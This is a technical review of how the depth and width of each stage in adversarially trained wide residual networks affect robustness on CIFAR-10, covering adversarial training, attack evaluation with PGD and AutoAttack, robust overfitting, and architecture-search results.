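# Reducing the width of the last stage, and dividing capacity among stages, in adversarially trained residual networks

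## Stages, parameters and compute in a residual network, and how robustness is measured

A residual network is a convolutional neural network, used mainly to classify images, in which each small group of layers, called a residual block, adds a correction to its input instead of computing an entirely new output. The blocks form a few successive stages. From the early stages to the late ones, the grid of image positions shrinks and the number of channels grows. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can change the predicted class by altering the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and the standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such images.

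Most of a residual network's parameters are in its last stage, nearest the output. From 2021 on, several research groups reported that adversarially trained networks resist attacks better with a smaller last stage, or with a deep and narrow shape at a fixed overall size. Whether the division among stages explains the improvement depends on how the researchers defined "fixed size" and measured robustness.

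### Blocks and stages

The networks in most of this work follow a design by Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, who write a block as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to block $l$ and $W_l$ are the block's weights. In their basic block, $F$ consists of two 3×3 convolutions. Each convolution follows batch normalization, which rescales the values to a common mean and spread, and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A 3×3 convolution computes each output value from a 3×3 patch of every input channel, where a channel is a grid of numbers covering the image.

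The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A wide residual network for CIFAR-10 starts with a 16-channel convolution, followed by three stages, an average over all remaining positions and a linear classifier. The stages have base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64, which are multiplied by a widening factor. The first block in each of the second and third stages moves its filter two positions at a time, which halves height and width, so the three stages work at 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8.

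Zagoruyko and Komodakis used the same widening factor and number of blocks in every stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, gave each stage $i$ its own depth $D_i$ (the number of blocks) and widening factor $W_i$. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a widening factor of 10. Its three stages have five blocks each and 160, 320 and 640 channels respectively. The number of layers in these networks is six times the number of blocks per stage, plus four (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). In WRN-34-10, the 15 blocks have two convolutions each, which makes 30 layers. The other four are the opening convolution and, in the first block of each stage, a 1×1 convolution that adjusts the input's channel count so that the block can add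 the input to $F$.

In the 2021 study's shorthand, the three stages of WRN-34-10 have widths w10-10-10 and depths d5-5-5. The layout w10-10-4 keeps the widths of the first two stages and narrows the third to 256 channels.

### Counting parameters and compute

A 3×3 convolution from $C_{in}$ to $C_{out}$ channels has $9\,C_{in}C_{out}$ weights. It applies every weight at each position of its $H \times W$ output grid, so it performs $9\,C_{in}C_{out}HW$ multiplications. *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing* (2022) gives the same product of the number of filters, input features, kernel area and output size. Papers on residual networks usually count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and call the total FLOPs, as *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) does.

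Doubling the channels throughout a stage doubles both $C_{in}$ and $C_{out}$, which multiplies weights and compute by four. Adding blocks increases weights and compute only in proportion to the number of blocks. Halving the height and width of the grid leaves a quarter of the positions, which cuts compute to a quarter. It does not change the number of weights, because a convolution uses the same filter at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* uses a design rule that doubles the number of filters when the grid's height and width halve. This keeps compute per layer constant but quadruples the weights per layer from one stage to the next.

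The third stage of WRN-34-10 serves as an example of the calculation. Its first convolution increases the channels from 320 to 640 and has 9 × 320 × 640 = 1.84 million weights. The other nine convolutions have 9 × 640 × 640 = 3.69 million weights each, or 33.2 million in total. The 1×1 convolution on the shortcut adds 0.2 million, which brings the stage to 35.2 million. Each weight is applied at 64 positions, so the stage takes 2.25 billion operations. The same calculation gives the other rows.

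| Stage | Grid | WRN-34-10: channels | Parameters | FLOPs | w10-10-4: channels | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 2.1M | 2.15G | 160 | 2.1M | 2.15G |
| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 8.8M | 2.25G | 320 | 8.8M | 2.25G |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 35.2M | 2.25G | 256 | 6.1M | 0.39G |
| Whole network | | | 46.2M | 6.66G | | 17.05M | 4.80G |

The last stage of WRN-34-10 holds 76% of the parameters but accounts for only a third of the compute, the same share as each of the other two stages. Cutting its widening factor from 10 to 4 removes 63% of the network's parameters and 28% of its FLOPs. The remaining 17.05 million parameters match the figure that Huang and colleagues report for w10-10-4, which was more robust than WRN-34-10 in their tests. The cut also breaks the doubling rule, because the third stage, at 256 channels, is now narrower than the second.

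The network applies each first-stage weight at 1,024 positions per image and each third-stage weight at 64, so a first-stage weight takes 16 times as much compute. Moving capacity toward the input therefore means fewer parameters for the same compute, or more compute for the same number of parameters, and "fixed size" can refer to either quantity. Widening all three stages of w10-10-4 by about 18% returns its compute to that of WRN-34-10, with roughly 24 million parameters, about half as many as WRN-34-10 has. Matching WRN-34-10's 46 million parameters instead requires widening the stages by a factor of about 1.65, which raises the compute to some 13G, nearly double that of WRN-34-10.

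The 2021 study doubled the widths of w10-10-4 to 20-20-8, named the result WRN-34-R, and compared it with WRN-34-12, a uniform network with a similar number of parameters but about half the compute. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022, a different Huang), reports 68.1 million parameters and 19.1G FLOPs for WRN-34-R, and 66.5 million parameters and 9.60G FLOPs for WRN-34-12.

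Changing the depths of the stages can lower the parameter count while raising the FLOPs. With nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and a widening factor of 10 (d9-7-1), the network has 22.2 million parameters, less than half as many as WRN-34-10. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 7.6G FLOPs, 14% more than WRN-34-10.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets up a contest over a single loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as the two halves of one saddle-point problem:

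$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct class and $x'$ is the altered image. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The bound $\epsilon$ is the most that any single colour value may change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes), it is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the colour scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255.

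No one can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size. Researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x'_k = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_{k-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'_{k-1}),\, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The step moves each value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any value that leaves the allowed range. Both Huang groups trained on CIFAR with ten steps of size 2/255. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network before the weights are updated. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training typically runs more than ten times slower than ordinary training. A difference in FLOPs between two networks therefore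 adds correspondingly more training time than it would in ordinary training.

Standard adversarial training (SAT) minimizes the cross-entropy on the altered image alone. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss, TRADES, with one term for accuracy on the clean image and one for stability:

$$L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

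The second term, written here with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as *SORA* (2026) restates it, measures how far the predicted probabilities shift between the clean and the altered image, without reference to the correct class. The factor $1/\lambda$ weights this term relative to the first, and its usual value on CIFAR-10 is 6. When Zhang and colleagues raised the factor from 1 to 6 with WRN-34-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. A comparison of two architectures therefore has to use the same loss and weighting for both.

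### PGD-20 and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness. PGD-20 is a quick attack that runs the procedure above for twenty steps. The 2021 Huang study used it with a step size of $\epsilon/10$.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two reasons why PGD overstates robustness. One is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point however long it runs. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output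 scores by a large constant can cause this and make the network look robust, without changing any of its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far
- Auto-PGD aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled
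- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, aimed at the same number of wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search with up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

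The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' TRADES model by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%, whereas AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%.

PGD-20 overstates robustness by an amount that varies with at least the training loss, so it can misrank networks. For the uniform WRN-34-12 on CIFAR-10, the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues reports 57.95% accuracy under PGD-20 after training with MART, an adversarial training method that gives special treatment to misclassified images, and 56.01% after training with TRADES. Under AutoAttack the order reverses, with 51.21% for MART and 51.83% for TRADES. A gain of a point or two under PGD-20 alone is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

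### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

In ordinary training, a large network's test error tends to keep falling, or at least not to rise, as training goes on. In adversarial training, the test error under attack can rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured this error on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack. It was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 4/255, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

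Early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when it performed best, recovers most of the lost robustness. With it, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, so much of the apparent progress in training methods came from when researchers stopped training. Rice and colleagues also varied the size of the model and still saw robust overfitting. They did not vary individual stages, but the result is evidence against the simplest guess about why a smaller last stage helps, which is that it leaves the network less capacity to overfit.

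Papers in this field report a "best" checkpoint, a "last" one, or both, and the two are not interchangeable. For WRN-34-12 under standard adversarial training, the 2021 study gives 49.18% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 46.06% at the last. This three-point difference is as large as the biggest gains the same study attributes to its reshaped networks. If researchers pick the best checkpoint by its score on the test images, the reported figure is slightly too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Rice and colleagues say the proper procedure is to choose the stopping point on a separate validation set, and they point out that the headline TRADES result relied on the test set instead.

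## 2018 to 2021: uniform widening and the first searches for robust architectures

### The case for more capacity

Early work on adversarial training held that a robust network has to be larger than an ordinary one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* argues that an ordinary classifier only has to separate the images of different classes, while a robust one has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary. A boundary that separates these boxes is more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves. For a given set of perturbations, the architecture limits how low the adversarial loss can go, so a network too small to represent such a boundary cannot become robust, however well the training works.

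The paper's experiments supported this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that classified accurately after ordinary training assigned every image to the same class after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has the same channel counts as WRN-34-10. The loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity rose. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, and the researchers expected larger networks to do better.

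The experiment widened every stage tenfold, so about three quarters of the added parameters went into the last one. It showed that a much wider network is more robust, but it could not show which stage had to be widened.

Later researchers continued to widen every stage by the same factor. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method under AutoAttack with seven earlier ones, all of which used wide residual networks with a single widening factor of 10 or 20. Using a common network such as WRN-34-10 made training methods easier to compare, but it also meant that hardly anyone varied the network's shape.

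### Perturbation stability and the cost of width

Wu and colleagues examined separately the two things that make an image robust. They write the training loss as

$$L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon}\big[L(f_\theta(x'),\, y) - L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the most that an allowed perturbation can add to it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ cancels the clean losses and leaves standard adversarial training. Replacing the bracket with a Kullback–Leibler divergence gives TRADES. This $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in Zhang and colleagues' notation.

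An image is robust if the network assigns it to the correct class under every allowed perturbation. This is the case exactly when the network classifies the clean image correctly and no perturbation changes the prediction:

$$\{x : \forall x',\ f(x') = y\} = \{x : f(x) = y\} \cap \{x : \forall x',\ f(x') = f(x)\}$$

The share of images in the last set is the perturbation stability. It counts unchanged predictions whether they are right or wrong, so a useless network that gives every image the same class has a stability of 100%. Wu and colleagues estimated stability with a PGD attack, which raises the loss on the correct class. This attack is not designed to change one wrong prediction to another, so the estimates are probably too high for misclassified images.

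They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, at three widening factors and six values of $\lambda$ from 6 to 21, and ran each setting three times. The table shows the averages at the usual $\lambda$ of 6 and at the $\lambda$ that gave each width its highest accuracy under PGD-20.

| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
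| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At a fixed $\lambda$, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. Between factors 5 and 10 these effects nearly cancelled, and the wider network was 0.27 points lower under PGD-20, less than the spread among its three runs. Raising $\lambda$ restored the advantage of width. At the best setting for each width, stability was almost the same, about 72%, and the wider networks gained through clean accuracy. Going from a factor of 1 to 5 added 7.6 points, while going from 5 to 10 added only 0.8 points and roughly quadrupled the parameters.

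The wider network's slight disadvantage at $\lambda = 6$ appeared only under PGD. Under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the network with widening factor 10 had 52.68% accuracy and the one with factor 5 had 52.13%. Under Square Attack, they had 57.64% and 56.79%. On CIFAR-100, the ranking under PGD was also the reverse of the ranking under these two attacks. These results support the claim that wide networks need stronger regularisation more than they support the claim that width makes a network less robust at the usual setting.

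This complicates every later comparison between WRN-34-10 and a narrower network, even when researchers train both with the same loss and weighting. With a weighting of 6, the network with widening factor 10 scored about 2.25 points below its best under PGD-20, and the network with factor 5 about 1.15 points below its best. A shared weighting can therefore favour the narrower network by around a point. Wu and colleagues varied the width of all stages together, so they did not measure the size of this effect when only the last stage is narrower.

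Standard adversarial training also needed a larger weight. With a widening factor of 10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 50.12% at $\lambda = 1$ to 55.78% at $\lambda = 2$. Wu and colleagues tried no larger $\lambda$, so the best value may be higher. They also studied robust overfitting, and in their TRADES runs robust accuracy dropped late in training mainly because stability fell, while clean accuracy held up.

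They attribute the reduced stability to how steeply the loss can change near an image. If the local Lipschitz constant, the largest slope within the allowed perturbations, is $K$, then no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by more than $\epsilon K$. For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of width $m$, whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove that the slope is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. Because this is only an upper bound, its growth with width does not prove that the slope itself grows. The bound also grows at the same rate with depth, so it gives no reason to prefer a deep, narrow network. As more direct evidence, they recorded the largest input gradient over the ten attack steps of each iteration of TRADES training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks.

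Tuning $\lambda$ on a wide network takes a lot of compute because each trial is a full adversarial training run. Wu and colleagues proposed width adjusted regularization, which first searches for the best $\lambda$ on a thin network and records the ratio of the clean loss to the added adversarial loss at the end of that training. While the wide network trains, the method raises $\lambda$ when the network's ratio is below the recorded one and lowers it when the ratio is above. For WRN-34-10, the final $\lambda$ was 16.43 and accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.46%. The whole process took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for tuning by hand. Under AutoAttack the network reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Some of that gain may come from the learning rate, which Wu and colleagues cut faster near the end of training than the original recipe did.

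### Searches for a repeated cell

Other researchers kept the same training method and looked for better architectures using neural architecture search, in which a program generates and scores candidate designs. In most of these searches, the program designs a cell, a small module of a few connected operations, and builds the network by stacking copies of it. To avoid training every candidate from scratch, researchers train one large network, the supernet, which contains all the candidates, and score each candidate using the supernet's weights.

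Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, used this method to find what robust cells have in common. Each of the 14 possible connections in their cell could carry a 3×3 separable convolution, an identity link that passes its input on unchanged, both or neither, which allows $2^{28}$ cells, about 270 million. A separable convolution filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. Guo and colleagues trained the supernet with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, drew 1,000 cells at random, trained each for three more epochs and measured its accuracy under PGD on held-out images.

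Cells with more connections were more robust. A linear classifier given only a cell's connections separated the 300 most robust cells from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy on the cells it was trained on, and almost all its weights were positive. But cells with more connections usually have more convolutions, and therefore more parameters in this search space. The finding is therefore partly another case of higher capacity improving robustness.

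Guo and colleagues also studied how to allocate parameters under a fixed budget, which they set by the number of convolutions in the cell. They compared convolutions between consecutive nodes with convolutions that skip over nodes. At small and medium budgets, cells with a larger share of their convolutions between consecutive nodes did better. Every cell in the network had the same design, so this result applies to allocation within a cell and does not show how to divide capacity among stages.

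Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, guided their search, RACL, by a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A perturbation passes through the cells in sequence, and each cell can enlarge it by at most a factor of its own Lipschitz constant, so the product of these constants limits the total enlargement. Within a cell, the bound adds up the constants of the operations, weighted by how strongly the search currently favours each operation and connection. An identity link has a constant of 1, and for a convolution they use the spectral norm of the weights, which is the largest factor by which the convolution can enlarge any input.

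For each choice, RACL learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single weight. It minimizes the classification loss while requiring the bound to stay below a target with a set probability, for which Dong and colleagues chose 0.9. They ran the search on a supernet of eight cells, six normal and two that halve the height and width of the grid, and then trained the resulting network adversarially. With 3.6 million parameters, it reached 49.34% accuracy under PGD-20, against 41.92% for a network of the same size from PC-DARTS, a search without the Lipschitz constraint.

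The search did not choose the size of any stage. The same normal cell appears throughout the network, and the bound has one factor per cell regardless of the cell's position. The search could favour a cell with a smaller constant, but it could not show whether the last stage should have fewer channels or fewer cells.

Mok and colleagues based AdvRush (2021) on the view that a network's own contribution to robustness, whatever the training method, is reflected in how smoothly its loss changes with the input. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that AdvRush adds a term to the search objective that favours candidates with a smoother loss around the input. To match AdvRush and RACL networks in size, the 2024 paper changes the number of repeated normal cells and the number of input channels of the first one. Changing either number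 scales the whole network rather than a particular stage.

### Searches in which the cells could differ

Two searches let parts of the network have different designs. Guo and colleagues dropped the repeated cell in a second search, which raised the number of possible networks to about $(10^8)^L$ for $L$ cells. The space was too large for them to train candidates in bulk, so they first screened them with a measure that required less computation. For each cell, they multiplied every input channel by every output channel and averaged the products over the image positions. They then measured how far the resulting matrix shifted between clean and adversarial images. In 50 sampled networks, a larger shift in the cells nearer the output correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

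For the final selection, Guo and colleagues started with 300 random networks, averaged the shift over the last ten cells of each, and rejected those above a threshold, which left 68. They trained these for three epochs and kept the most robust one, RobNet-free, which has 5.49 million parameters and reached 52.74% accuracy under PGD-20 after full adversarial training. RobNet-large, a network of 6.89 million parameters from the repeated-cell search, reached 49.44%.

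In this search, one stage could end up with more convolutions than another, so the division of parameters among stages varied as a side effect. However, the search did not choose channel counts or the number of cells per stage, and Guo and colleagues drew no conclusion about how many convolutions a stage should have. The screening result suggests that robust and fragile networks differ in how far the features of their late cells shift, but it does not show that these cells should be smaller.

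Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, addressed a flaw in such searches. Candidates in a supernet differ in size, and the larger ones tend to score higher for that reason alone. With 44 initial channels, their candidates ranged from 304 to 1,344 million FLOPs. A design that wins at this stage may lose to another once researchers scale both to the same budget. (Their FLOPs are about twice those used elsewhere in this subject, because they count a multiplication and its addition separately. They give 1,110 million for ResNet-18, a smaller residual network with four stages, and the usual count gives about 555 million.)

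Their remedy was to train eight supernets with between 12 and 64 initial channels. They scored each candidate in every supernet by the average of its clean and adversarial accuracy, fitted a curve that levels off as FLOPs increase, and used it to estimate the score at the target size. The ranking of two designs can change with the number of initial channels. With 24 channels, one design scored 0.594 and another 0.572, but with 64 channels the first scored 0.636 and the second 0.648, although the second needed fewer FLOPs.

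Ning and colleagues tried two layouts for the eight cells. In the first, every cell had its own design. In the second, the normal cells within a stage shared a design, which could differ between stages. These stage-level designs specified connections and operations. The initial channel count set the width of the whole network, and the positions of the eight cells were fixed. Stages could again differ in their number of convolutions, but Ning and colleagues did not analyse how convolutions were divided among them. Giving each stage one design brought no clear gain. At a target of 2,000 million FLOPs by their count, accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.5% with stage-level designs and 53.6% with eight separate designs.

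In their 2021 study of wide residual networks, Huang and colleagues said that earlier searches had not varied depth or width. RobNet, RACL and the multi-shot search by Ning and colleagues indeed did not vary the number of channels or the number of blocks or cells in each stage. But a cell with more consecutive convolutions is deeper, so where cells could differ, depth and parameters could shift between stages indirectly. Searches that set the size of each stage came only after 2023.

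### The searched networks under a common recipe

The searches reported gains of several points, but much of this came from differences in training. Guo and colleagues reported 45.60% under PGD-20 for ResNet-18, while Ning and colleagues reported 51.9% for the same network. This 6.3-point difference exceeds RobNet-free's 5.6-point lead over WRN-28-10 in Guo and colleagues' paper. One likely cause is robust overfitting. Guo and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and first cut the learning rate after 100, which left another 100 epochs for overfitting to develop. Ning and colleagues also made their first cut after 100 epochs but stopped training ten epochs later. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain labels.

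Ning and colleagues' comparisons with RobNet on CIFAR-10 have the same weakness, because most of the RobNet figures match those in the original paper. Their gain over ResNet-18, which they trained themselves, was much smaller. Their network for the 1,000-million target reached 52.7% under PGD-20, 0.8 points more than ResNet-18, with slightly fewer FLOPs and less than a third of the parameters. The ranking also changed on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where this small network reached 61.6% and their network for the 1,560-million target reached 57.0%.

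In a 2022 study, Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained three of the searched designs with the same TRADES recipe, at about 33 million parameters and 5G FLOPs each, and tested them with AutoAttack. WRN-28-10, trained the same way, has 36.5 million parameters and also needs about 5G FLOPs.

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 47.48% |
| RACL | 51.37% |
| WRN-28-10 | 51.66% |
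| AdvRush | 52.90% |

RobNet-large-v2 is RobNet-large with more channels and more cells. In Guo and colleagues' test it had beaten WRN-28-10 by 3.4 points under PGD-20, but here it was 4.2 points behind. Its original lead therefore depended on the test conditions, but the attack, the loss and the training schedule all changed between the two tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

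The common recipe is also a hard test for designs found in small supernets. Dong and colleagues reported their main results for a network of 3.6 million parameters, about a ninth of the size used in the retraining, and Ning and colleagues had shown that the ranking of two designs can change as they are scaled up. The comparison also used a different RobNet from RobNet-free, the strongest network in Guo and colleagues' paper. Only AdvRush kept a lead over the uniform wide residual network, scoring 1.2 points higher with about 10% fewer parameters. This is some evidence that connections and operations matter at a fixed size.

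## 2021: the grid search that favoured a smaller last stage

In their 2021 study, Huang and colleagues varied the number of blocks and channels in each stage, which earlier architecture searches had not set. They mostly used a plain grid search. They kept the residual block of WRN-34-10 and changed only the stage depths $D_i$ and widening factors $W_i$, so new operations or connections cannot account for differences between their networks. In the exploratory runs, they used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and scored each network by its accuracy under PGD-20 on the full test set.

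### The depth grid

In the first experiment, each of the three stages kept a widening factor of 10 and had one, three, five, seven or nine blocks. Huang and colleagues trained all 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 networks. The standard layout, d5-5-5, ranked 45th. The five best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

| Layout | Total blocks | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
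|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d9-7-1 | 17 | 22.19M | 7.6G | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| d9-9-1 | 19 | 25.88M | 8.5G | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| d7-9-3 | 19 | 39.71M | 8.5G | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| d7-7-1 | 15 | 21.27M | 6.7G | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| d7-5-1 | 13 | 17.58M | 5.7G | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| d5-5-5 | 15 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.06% | 51.43% |

The FLOPs follow from the channel counts and grid sizes. Huang and colleagues report the parameters and accuracies.

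Each block after the first in a stage adds 0.47G FLOPs, whichever stage it is in. It adds 0.46 million parameters in the first stage, 1.84 million in the second and 7.37 million in the third. Compute in this grid therefore depends only on the total number of blocks, while the parameter count depends mostly on the depth of the last stage.

The d7-7-1 row is the most informative because this network has as many blocks as d5-5-5 and needs the same compute. It has fewer than half the parameters, yet it scored 1.5 points higher. The winner, d9-7-1, beat d5-5-5 by 2.6 points, but some of that lead may come from its extra compute. d7-5-1 used 14% less compute than d5-5-5 and still scored 1.5 points higher.

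Huang and colleagues concluded from the grid that more parameters do not necessarily make a network more robust. They pointed out that networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and that the scores of networks with around 20 million parameters differed by about six points. Both comparisons are confounded by other differences between the networks. Every network in the grid with over 80 million parameters has nine blocks in its last stage. At the smaller size, d9-7-1 and d1-1-3 have the same number of convolution weights, 22.17 million. But d1-1-3, which scored 50% or less, has only five blocks and needs 1.9G FLOPs, a quarter as much as d9-7-1. Part of the spread at a fixed parameter count therefore reflects differences in total depth and compute.

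Comparing d5-5-1 with d5-1-5 is fairer, because both have 11 blocks and need about 4.8G FLOPs. d5-5-1 scored at least 52.5%, while d5-1-5 scored at most 50% despite having more than twice as many parameters. Removing four blocks from the second stage therefore did much more harm than removing four from the third.

In their plot of the grid, Huang and colleagues labelled the networks that scored at least 52.5% and those that scored 50% or less. Eight of the ten networks in the upper group have a single block in the last stage. Only a fifth of all the networks in the grid do, so about two of the ten would if the depth of the last stage made no difference. All eight also have at least five blocks in each of the other stages. Every network in the lower group has a single block in the first or second stage, and some of them, such as d5-1-1, have a single block in the last stage too. A short last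 stage therefore did not help a network with too few blocks earlier on. One of the ten best, d9-9-5, kept the standard five blocks in its last stage and had more blocks in the first two.

The same pattern held among the networks that differ from d5-5-5 in only one stage. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, and removing them from the last stage raised it. Huang and colleagues conjectured that the early stages need enough capacity to learn the altered images that adversarial training produces.

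### Narrowing one stage at a time

For width, Huang and colleagues did not train a full grid. They started from w10-10-10 and reduced the widening factor of one stage at a time to 8, 6, 4 or 2. Narrowing the last stage gave these results:

| Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w10-10-10 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| w10-10-8 | 33.80M | 5.9G | 87.17% | 52.62% |
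| w10-10-6 | 24.10M | 5.2G | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| w10-10-4 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| w10-10-2 | 12.66M | 4.5G | 86.79% | 53.95% |

Cutting the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.2 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The gain therefore came from more of the correctly classified images keeping their class under attack, which Huang and colleagues attributed to a smaller Lipschitz constant. They preferred narrowing the last stage to shortening it because w10-10-4 is about as robust as d9-7-1 but has 23% fewer parameters and needs 37% less compute.

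Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robustness until the factor reached 4, and a further cut to 2 made little difference. The network needs between 4.7G and 4.8G FLOPs whichever single stage has its factor set to 4, but robustness rose only when that stage was the last. This is evidence that the gain does not come from lower compute or from a general benefit of narrower networks.

The size of the gain is less certain, because Huang and colleagues gave only one score per network in each table. They stated in the published paper's checklist that they had reported error bars, but the tables contain none. Some networks have different scores in different tables. WRN-34-10 has 51.43% in the depth table and 52.04% in the width table, and w10-10-4 has 54.28% in the width table and 54.99% in a later one. The clean accuracies also differ, so these are probably separate training runs.

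Scores can thus differ by 0.6 or 0.7 points without any change in architecture, so the order of the five best depth layouts is uncertain, as is the order of w10-10-4 and w10-10-2. Depending on which scores one compares, WRN-34-10 trailed w10-10-4 by 2.2 to 3.6 points and d7-7-1 by 0.9 to 1.5. The highest of 125 single scores is also probably partly luck, so the exact lead of d9-7-1 is less reliable than the pattern among the networks near the top.

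### How far the last stage can shrink

The network with the last stage removed entirely (d5-5-0) scored about two points lower than WRN-34-10. Shortening the last stage to one block or narrowing it to a factor of 2 each improved on the baseline, but when Huang and colleagues combined the two changes, the network scored about 52%, the same as WRN-34-10. That is still a good result for its size, since it has only about a quarter of the baseline's parameters.

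Huang and colleagues then combined the five best depth layouts with the five widths in the table above, which gave 25 networks. None was more robust than w10-10-4 with its standard five blocks per stage. The combinations reached about the same 54% and needed more compute. Their example was d7-9-3 with w10-10-4. Based on its layer sizes, this network needs about 7.5G FLOPs, which is 12% more than WRN-34-10 and 56% more than w10-10-4 with five blocks per stage. Huang and colleagues instead said it needs twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10.

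These experiments support a last stage of moderate size, but they do not establish that a factor of 4 is best. Huang and colleagues tried widths only in steps of two, held the other two stages at 10 while changing the last, and noted that a finer search might find a better network.

### Scaling the reshaped network

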